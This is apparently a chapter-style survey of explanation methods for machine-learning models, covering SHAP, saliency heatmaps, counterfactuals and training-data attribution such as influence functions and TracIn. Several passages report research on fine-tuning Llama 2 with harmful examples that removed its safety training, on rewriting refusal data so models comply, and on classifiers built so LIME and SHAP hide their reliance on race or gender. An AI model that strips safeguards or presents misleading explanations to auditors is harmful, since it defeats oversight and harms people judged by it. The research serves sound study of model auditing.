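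If our applicant knows that the bank uses either Model A or Model B, she can't tell which from her scores of 3/8. But if she knows that the model is a weighted sum of two yes/no features, each equally common among applicants, she can recover Model B completely. Each score is half of that feature's weight, so both weights must be 3/4. Since her prediction is 1, the constant must be −1/2.

Günther and colleagues prove that this contrast holds generally for numerical features. SHAP is uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree sorts people by a series of thresholds, and with enough thresholds it can put any applicant in a tiny box of her own. Her SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who exactly match her on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs to a random group of other people without changing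 her scores. If she knows a maximum depth for the tree, the number of possible boxes is limited, and SHAP becomes informative.

SHAP is uninformative even for a model that adds up one deep tree per feature, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. We can't infer what an income of 0.63 contributes from what 0.62 contributes, because the tree may have a threshold between them. Gradients have a similar weakness, because a nearly straight line with tiny wiggles can have any slope at a single point. The gradient is informative only if the slope can't change too fast.

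A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With an income of 0.8, you would have got the loan." Unlike a score, it describes an actual decision. Günther and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general, unless the stated change is the smallest that works. Otherwise, the applicant learns only the decision at exactly 0.8, and a complex model might refuse her at 0.81.

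If 0.8 is the nearest point at which the decision changes, she also knows that every smaller change would have failed. The explanation is therefore informative for all these classes, but it only tells her which changes won't work, and she still can't be sure about 0.81. Practical software doesn't even guarantee that smaller changes would fail, because it searches for a nearby change and may miss the nearest one.

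The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex model can satisfy each one by adjusting its behaviour in a tiny region. Information about the model's simplicity does help, such as a maximum tree depth or a range around the input within which the gradient stays stable. The theorems cover tables of numbers, and Günther and colleagues leave images and text for future work.

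### Whether heatmaps depend on the model

For images, attribution methods score every pixel, and software displays the scores as a heatmap. A convincing heatmap, such as one that outlines the bird in a photograph, may not reflect how the model works, because a program with no access to the model could also outline the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

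Heatmaps from plain gradients changed when the team randomised the network's weights, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave almost the same heatmaps for a network with random weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost at once. But the bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

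In another test, the team trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, although the network did no better than chance on new digits.

Later work narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. It uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlights the right object for a trained network and gives a visibly different map for a random one. When an image contains a single object, a good method and an edge detector may both outline it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, do respond to randomised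 parameters. A method can pass the test and still mislead, because the test only checks whether its scores depend on the parameters.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what drives the scores in a network that has learned its task. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to distinguish them. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

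The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. They ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time on similar test images, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If heatmaps revealed what a network had learned, they should have given the watermark far more importance for these networks than for the others.

The watermark's importance barely differed between the three groups of networks. In all three, the watermarked area received about twice the importance of an average part of the picture, and the same area received about average importance when the watermark was absent. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or had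 appeared equally on both animals explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

The heatmaps may still have been faithful despite that last result. The accuracy of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 85% on test images where the watermark was more common on dogs, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a high score may have correctly reflected that effect. But an engineer can't use a score that is high in every case to tell whether a network has learned a shortcut.

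Clark and colleagues also repeated the study with the colour scale reversed, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. Yet the SHAP variant gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained on watermarked images. This may be because its formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, a pixel stored as a number near 0 gets a score near 0, however strongly the network responds to it.

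In a separate study using images of animals and vehicles, the scores from all but one method also followed brightness. Clark and colleagues tested only one common type of image network with default settings, so other networks or settings might do better.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a model for shortcuts often doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, simulated this situation using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used a network as a "spurious" model if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as a "normal" model if it switched fewer than 10%.

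When the team knew about the tag and examined images containing it, the heatmaps of spurious networks highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, these heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the team knew about it.

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. For the dog photographs, plain gradients gave a similarity of 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from this whether her network relied on it.

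If the images contain no tag, the engineer has to notice something odd about the other heatmaps. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced different maps for spurious and normal networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's scale. But an engineer usually has only one network and so can't compare its maps with those of a normal one.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on spurious signals, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not people had heard that such signals were possible. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about the signals and used a concept-based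 method, which lets the user test for a named pattern. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown signals.

An owner may also want to hide which features a model relies on. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used only race or gender to make decisions, but LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for them.

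### When methods disagree

People who distrust one explanation method often run several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a refused loan where one method scored a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against.

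Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top features that two methods place in the same position. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 features was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

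For images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things. Take a model that outputs 3 × income + savings, and an applicant with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.9. The gradient is 3 for income and 1 for savings, which ranks income first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.6 for income and 0.9 for savings, which ranks savings first. The gradient shows which feature would change the output faster, while Integrated Gradients shows which contributed more to the output relative to the baseline. Krishna and colleagues found the same divide on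 tabular data, where plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

Practitioners could choose between conflicting explanations if they knew which question they were asking, but few chose that way. When the team showed them such conflicts, 86% of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. They picked SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it.

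### What the scores are good for

Defenders of feature attribution can reply that the theorems concern worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues require a rule to work for every model in a rich class, and Günther and colleagues count a model as excluded only if the explanation makes it impossible. Real training may rarely produce the strange models the proofs rely on. An explanation that leaves such a model possible could still make it unlikely, and Günther and colleagues suggest this as a topic for future research.

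The reply has merit, but it does not make SHAP reliable for predicting the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP performed close to guessing on networks they had trained in the usual way. They also proved that, on average over a family of simple curves, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. Anyone who relies on a model being ordinary also needs reason to think it is. A bank's engineers may have one, but a customer or regulator may know only what the bank discloses.

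Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that the scores measure something well defined. SHAP reports how much each feature contributes to the difference between this prediction and the average, given a rule for filling in missing features and for averaging over the orders in which features are added. Both scores of 3/8 are correct by that definition. For a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score is exactly its contribution minus the average of that contribution. Readers can tell what the scores measure if a report names the method, the comparison data and the way of filling in missing features.

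The scores are also useful in debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm. For example, heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to the side markers on their chest X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues recommend heatmaps for checking a visible signal that the engineer already suspects, using images that contain it. A normal network, which doesn't rely on the signal, can produce the same heatmap, so the engineer still has to test the suspicion on the model itself. Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test to sort their networks into spurious and normal, adding the signal to images and counting how many predictions switched.

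## Explanations by training data

A heatmap may show that a model relies on a hospital tag in an X-ray, but not which training images led it to do so. Training data attribution scores training examples by their influence on the model's output. With such scores, the bank could tell the refused applicant, "The model turned you down because of these 40 borrowers, who had savings and low incomes and defaulted." If this causal claim is true, a model trained without those 40 records would have treated her differently.

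### Removing one record

Most methods try to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how much an output changes after removing one example from the training set and retraining the model. Researchers usually measure this change using the loss, which is low when the output is close to a chosen answer. If the loss rises without the example, the example supported that answer.

A model with one parameter, θ, gives a simple example of the leave-one-out effect. The model outputs θ for every input. Its training records are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and its loss on a record z is ½(θ − z)². The mean of the records minimizes the average loss, so training ends at θ = 6. On a query whose right answer is 4, the model's loss is ½(6 − 4)² = 2. Training without the 14 gives θ = 4, the mean of the remaining records, and the loss on the query is 0. The leave-one-out effect of the 14 is therefore 0 − 2 = −2, which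 means this record was making the model worse on the query.

Retraining is easy here, but for a language model trained on billions of sentences, measuring the effect of each one this way would take billions of training runs.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were removed, without retraining the model. They estimate the effect of giving the example slightly less weight, then extrapolate linearly to full removal. Frank Hampel described them in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

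1. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ).
2. Add an extra term, ε × L(θ, z), for the example z under study. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z completely. Call the new minimum θ(ε).
3. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0.
4. Since this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z).
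5. The loss on a query z′ changes at the rate ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ × dθ/dε. Multiplying by −1/n, the value of ε that removes z, gives the estimate:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ*, z)

The rightmost term, ∇L(θ*, z), is the training example's gradient, which gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters raises the average loss quickly, so removing one example shifts them little. This is why the formula uses the inverse of H. The query's gradient, ∇L(θ*, z′), converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss.

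The gradient for the record 14 is 6 − 14 = −8, the curvature is 1, and the query's gradient is 6 − 4 = 2. The formula predicts that θ will move by −8/5 = −1.6, to 4.4, and that the query's loss will change by 2 × (−1.6) = −3.2. The loss starts at 2, so this change would make it negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

The prediction is wrong for two reasons. First, the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, a fifth of which comes from the 14. Without that fifth, the curvature would be 4/5 and the predicted move exactly −2. Second, the formula extrapolates the query's loss in a straight line, although the loss flattens as θ approaches 4. At θ = 4.4 the actual loss is 0.08, a fall of 1.92, so nearly all the error in the final figure comes from the straight-line extrapolation.

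| Record removed | New mean | True change in query loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| 4 (either one) | 6.5 | +1.125 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | −2 | −3.2 |

All the nonzero estimates are wrong in size, but they rank the records correctly, which is enough for an engineer deciding which records to inspect first. The errors also shrink as the data set grows, because each record is then a smaller share of it.

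### Why neural networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. In some directions the loss is also flat or curves downwards, so H may have no usable inverse.

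The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes its result. In the model of the mean, λ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the predicted move, so the estimate for the model without the 14 becomes 5.2 instead of 4.4.

Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that such estimates roughly describe how the trained model would change if training resumed from its current parameters with less weight on the example and a penalty for large changes. A network retrained from scratch without the example can turn out quite different, so an influence score can be accurate for resumed training and still be wrong about the effect of removing the example.

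The size of H is also a problem. A network with 100 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers compress the gradients and approximate the curvature. The crudest approximation drops H altogether and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC is more careful and approximates the curvature of each layer using two much smaller matrices.

Even the exact leave-one-out effect may be the wrong target. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that it depends heavily on the randomness of training. It can also miss the effect of a group of documents. If a hundred documents contain the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each correctly scores near zero, even though the model learned the fact from the group.

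### Following the training run

Other methods look at how training unfolded instead of only where it ended. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up an example's contributions over the steps at which training used it:

score = Σ (step size) × (query's gradient · example's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means the updates from this example lowered the query's loss.

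The loan model trained first on a borrower who had both features and repaid, then on one with savings alone who defaulted. The answer to be explained is "will default", given for the refused applicant, who also has savings alone. At the first step, her gradient is 0.5 for savings and the constant and 0 for income, while the repaying borrower's is −0.5 for all three, so that borrower's TracIn score is −0.5. At the second step, her gradient and the defaulter's are both 0.73 for savings and the constant, so the defaulter's score is 2 × 0.73² ≈ 1.07. The signs mean that the defaulter's record pushed the model towards refusing her, while the repaying borrower's pushed it away. The model's loss on her case rose by about 0.6 at the first step and fell by about 0.8 at the second, so TracIn gets the directions right and the sizes roughly right.

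TracIn does not account for how later training alters an early change to the parameters. In the model of the mean, with a step size of 0.1, each later step on the full data shrinks a displacement of θ by 10%, so only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. Methods that "unroll" the training run carry each change through all the updates that followed. They aim to estimate the effect of leaving an example out of a single update while the rest of the run uses the same batches.

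Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the true effects, obtained by retraining. They found that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW. AdamW scales each parameter's step by running averages of past gradients, so omitting an example also changes later steps. A formula that accounts for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 at the lowest of three step sizes, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

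The formula still works poorly when training steps are large. At the largest step size the team tried on the Llama model, the improved correlation was only 0.28, and for a small image network it was 0.09. The formula uses a straight-line approximation at each update, which introduces a small error. These errors grow with step size and accumulate over the rest of the run, so scores for examples from early in a long run are the least reliable.

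MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, also unrolls the training run. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, such methods could match the leave-one-out effect more closely but are hard to scale to many queries. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records their outputs, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the list of examples included. The evidence comes from real changes to the training set, but collecting it takes many training runs.

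### Why a text match is weaker evidence

OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues released in 2025 for the open OLMo language models, searches the training data for passages that share wording with the model's output. It uses neither gradients nor retraining, and it works on trillions of words. Users can read the matching documents and verify that they were in the training data.

Finding a document in the training data does not show that it affected the output. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document, having learned it from paraphrases or put it together from other material. A record that does not match the query can also have a larger effect than one that does. In the model of the mean, a search for records matching the query at 4 returns the two 4s. Removing one of them raises the loss by 1.125, but removing the 2 raises it by 2.5, because the 2 does more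 to hold the mean down. A publisher that finds its article through such a search has learned that the developer trained on the article, which may matter a great deal in a copyright dispute, but not that the article affected the answer.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Because retraining a large model thousands of times is infeasible, many tests rely on training examples that should be influential. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each on mixtures of harmless instructions and 20 harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples alone undid Llama 2's safety training, raising its rate of harmful answers on a set of test prompts from 0.24% to 91%, while the harmless examples alone had almost no effect. For each harmful answer, the team checked whether the training example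 with the highest influence score was one of the harmful ones.

When half the training examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods correctly traced Llama 2's harmful answers to harmful examples at least 92% of the time. When 8% were harmful, they did so 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking an example at random. For an answer explaining how to commit insider trading, one influence estimate picked an example about recycling paper, and two other methods picked an explanation of linear regression. A simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal states in the model, picked instructions for identity theft. This method was right 97.7% of the time when 8% of the examples were harmful.

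Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, with the damping that these models need, the inverse of H is close to a constant, so the curvature calculation takes a lot of compute but adds little to a plain comparison of gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, they argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its behaviour.

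The argument about distance is the weakest of the three. An influence function uses the query's gradient, so an example's score depends on the direction in which it moves the parameters as well as how far, and two moves of equal length can have very different effects. The test may also be unfair for a leave-one-out estimate. The 20 harmful examples were responsible as a group, but if 19 of them would have done the same damage, each one alone made little difference. A low score for a harmful example is therefore not necessarily an error, though this doesn't justify a ranking that puts linear regression first.

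Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such repetition in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so that a correct answer could come only from their documents. They then varied the number of documents that stated each fact. For the made-up functions, the method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document and less than 10% when each had 50. The recovery rate of an influence function with a version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero.

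Similarity of internal states, which did best in the tests by Li and colleagues, did poorly throughout those by Yu and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference. Harmful requests resemble one another, and so do exercises of the same type, whereas Yu and colleagues worded their questions unlike any training document. A keyword search did well because the names of the invented functions were unique.

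Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how methods score a document. The usual score averages over all the document's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, although only a few of them state the fact. The standard loss makes this worse because each token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it is the word that states the fact.

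The team removed this factor by using a different loss for the scores, and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In a case with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, a plain comparison of gradients recovered 1% of the correct documents. Counting only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

That result concerns invented facts in a data set the team designed. The team also ran a removal test on an existing benchmark of real facts, deleting the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Deleting the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the new loss. For the influence function, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. The removal test is better evidence than the recovery of matching documents because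 it measures what the explanation implies, that the model would have done worse without the documents.

### Training with and without a property

Fine-tuning adds a small amount of data to a finished model, but most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase of training. Researchers had mostly assumed that high-scoring examples in pretraining data were relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption by training models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a chosen property.

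Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To test a fact, the team removed the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland, and many that mention only the rarer name.

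They kept only test items that the full model got right and the model trained without the property got wrong, because the removed sentences had demonstrably made the difference on those items. Then they scored a sample of 5 million training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version than the incorrect one. If the scores work, the top ten should come mostly from the removed set.

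| Property | Share of the top ten with the property (best influence method) | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | lower |
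| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

In most cases, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest. But an explanation shows a reader only the top few sentences, and there the results are uneven. The keyword search is perfect for "himself" probably because the two versions of each sentence differ only in that word. The highest figure, 86%, needs some care because relatively few test items can have met the condition that removal made a difference. Removing sentences of the "There are few cars" type barely hurt the larger models' accuracy, perhaps because the filter had missed some of them.

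Facts were hard to remove by filtering. Of the facts that the first corpus supported well, the full model got 18.8% right, and filtering lowered this by only 3.7 points. The filtered model sometimes got a fact right that the full model got wrong. For instance, removing the sentences about Warsaw could make "Prague" the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, because a competing answer was gone. Removing data about one subject can therefore change the answer to a question about another, which an explanation that lists only supporting documents would miss.

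The comparison also needs an incorrect sentence, but someone who wants to know why a model produced a sentence usually has only that sentence. Without the incorrect version, the rankings stayed about the same for two of the patterns and for facts, but for "himself" and "anymore" the correct sentence alone was not enough.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single architecture, and their largest model is far smaller than current systems. They suggest that influence functions may pick out more abstract similarities in larger models, as some earlier work found.

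### Evidence that does not look like the answer

A sentence outside the removed set isn't necessarily a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links a boy to "his", so a model could learn something about "himself" from it.

This defence needs independent support, because people who look for a connection between two sentences will often find one. Two studies provide some. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase of the type "a beautiful five days" from a training set, and the model still learned the construction from related ones. In a 2026 study of 15 grammatical patterns, which Sindlinger and colleagues discuss, Dai and colleagues took the sentences that did not contain the pattern and deleted those with the highest influence scores.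 The model's accuracy fell further than when they deleted the same number of random sentences, so the scores had identified sentences that mattered and that a search for the pattern would have missed. However, Oba and colleagues found in 2024 that models failed to generalise from indirect evidence about invented words.

The defence is less convincing for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of these may have had a real effect, since a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris" whatever the question. But 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these to a step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. These fragments are therefore not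 evidence of how the model learned the fact.

Better approximations of the curvature help. In the same experiments, K-FAC was the best method for all four grammatical patterns, and the baseline that ignores curvature was consistently the weakest. For facts, a third method, TrackStar, did slightly better than K-FAC.

### Whether the methods agree

Different methods of tracing an output to training data may identify different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks, with 1,000 documents for each combination. The methods belong to four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or shared words.

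For every model, rankings from different families had little in common. Even within the gradient family, the influence function's full ranking barely correlated with those of the plain gradient comparisons. The methods agreed more on a simpler task, predicting which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within a family, these predictions were often more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Between families, only the methods based on shared words and those based on similar meaning predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

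The study can't determine which family of methods is right because it has no record of which documents mattered. In a sample they read by hand, Schoenegger and Roth found that keyword methods often matched boilerplate in the instructions. Methods based on gradients or similarity tended to group examples by the kind of response they called for. Some of these groups combined examples about safety with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. The two topics are unrelated, but neither is directly about solving a task.

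Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Feature attribution has the same weakness, but people have proposed using training data scores to compensate the data's owners. A company that doesn't want to pay a publisher could then look for a method that ranks the publisher's articles low.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

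If influence scores are right, deleting the examples that support a behaviour should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models by measuring how often the models decline to answer questions with no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most positive scores and the 2.5% with the most negative. One example that supposedly supports declining asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that she is fictional.

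Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight more widely showed no consistent pattern either. These results count against influence functions, which are meant to predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

The team then kept the questions but rewrote the responses, so that the model learned either to decline or to answer. This shifted all four models in the intended direction, and considerably more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The results for refusing dangerous requests were similar. On one safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal left the score at 0.825. Doubling their weight should have raised the score, but it gave 0.816. Rewriting the same examples to comply with the requests lowered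 the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores find examples that can influence the behaviour, even though deletion fails to show this. That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it is a much weaker defence of explanations. Rewriting puts new content into the training set, so its effect depends on what the model learns from the new responses. "The model declines because it saw this example" is a claim about the original response, so the deletion experiments are the relevant test.

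### Asking about a concept or a region

Some of the trouble may come from the query. An influence function explains the loss on one exact piece of text, including its incidental words, when the person asking wants to know about something more general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the example of a model, fine-tuned partly on offensive opinions, that answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. A standard influence function traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

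Their method replaces the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a trait, here "evil". They then calculate how each training example affects the activity along that direction:

score = ∇(strength of the concept on the query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇(loss on the training example)

For the answer about revenge, this led to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The team also tested the scores by retraining on parts of four data sets, in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained things like bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model less "evil", as rated by another language model. Concept-based scores worked better than standard influence functions on every data set. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could make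 a model worse than training on the full mixture.

These deletions worked where those of Luo and colleagues did not. One likely reason is that half of each data set carried the trait. Li and colleagues also found that influence functions did well when half the examples were harmful and badly when only 8% were. On a more realistic collection of conversations, in which 2–3% of the data were toxic, Kowal and colleagues got the best results from a much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the concept and uses no gradients. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that this filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The filter was also about 20 times faster than an influence function. But it works before any fine-tuning and does not estimate what the model would have been like without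 an example, so its success is not evidence for an explanation of a particular output.

A concept-based explanation also depends on whether the chosen direction represents the trait. For example, if the direction responds to violent vocabulary instead, the method will find training examples that contain such vocabulary.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a method for finding which parts of a training image mattered, which naming the image alone doesn't reveal. The method scores each training image based on the similarity between its gradient and the query's, then applies feature attribution to that score to produce a heatmap of the training image. If the training image shows a person with a dog, the heatmap highlights the person when the query is a picture of a person and the dog when the query is a picture of a dog.

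Their approach gives the right answer in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear model has to learn that the output is the sum of two features. The second feature is 0 in all but one of its training examples, and that one example has only the second feature. When the model makes a prediction for an input that also has only the second feature, the whole prediction comes from that example, and within it from that feature. The approach correctly identifies both. In deep networks, the heatmaps combine two approximations with known weaknesses. Gradient similarity was the least reliable method in the language experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, and a gradient heatmap can highlight a feature that the network does not rely on. Still, if a heatmap highlights a patch in the corner of a training image, an engineer can test whether the patch matters by covering it and retraining the model.

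### What the records leave out

Even if all these problems were solved, and someone could state exactly how removing any set of training examples would change any output, that would not show how the program computes its outputs. For example, two programs can both output 6, the mean of the records 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14. One stores only the mean and outputs it on request. The other stores all five records and averages them on each request. The effect of every removal is easy to state here, because there are only 30 ways to remove some of the records and keep at least one. If both programs are rebuilt after any of these removals, their outputs will still agree.

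Yet the two programs compute the output differently. Changing the 6 to a 7 in the first program changes its answer to 7, whereas in the second program the only 6 is a record, and changing it to a 7 moves the answer to 6.2. To remove the 14's influence, someone can delete it from the second program, which then outputs 4, but they have to retrain the first. Some researchers now trace individual components of a network back to the training examples that shaped them, but they first have to look inside the model to identify those components.

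## Explanations fitted to the person who receives them

SHAP scores or a ranking of training records can be correct but useless to an applicant whose loan the bank refused. Designers therefore often tailor an explanation's content and wording to a particular person or group. A loan officer, for instance, may mainly want to know whether the bank entered the applicant's details correctly.

The main argument for tailoring is that explaining is something one person does for another, so an accurate account that nobody understands explains nothing. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe a bank that sends a layperson SHAP scores as the reason for refusing credit. They call this explanation incoherent, a fault they list separately from unfaithfulness, so the scores may still be correct. In another example, a bank lists the 100 most important features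 for an applicant who needed only $200 more income to qualify.

### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

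One of Miller's main findings is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture as a spider. If someone asks why it didn't choose "beetle", the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the person asks why it didn't choose "octopus", the number of legs doesn't explain the choice, and the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

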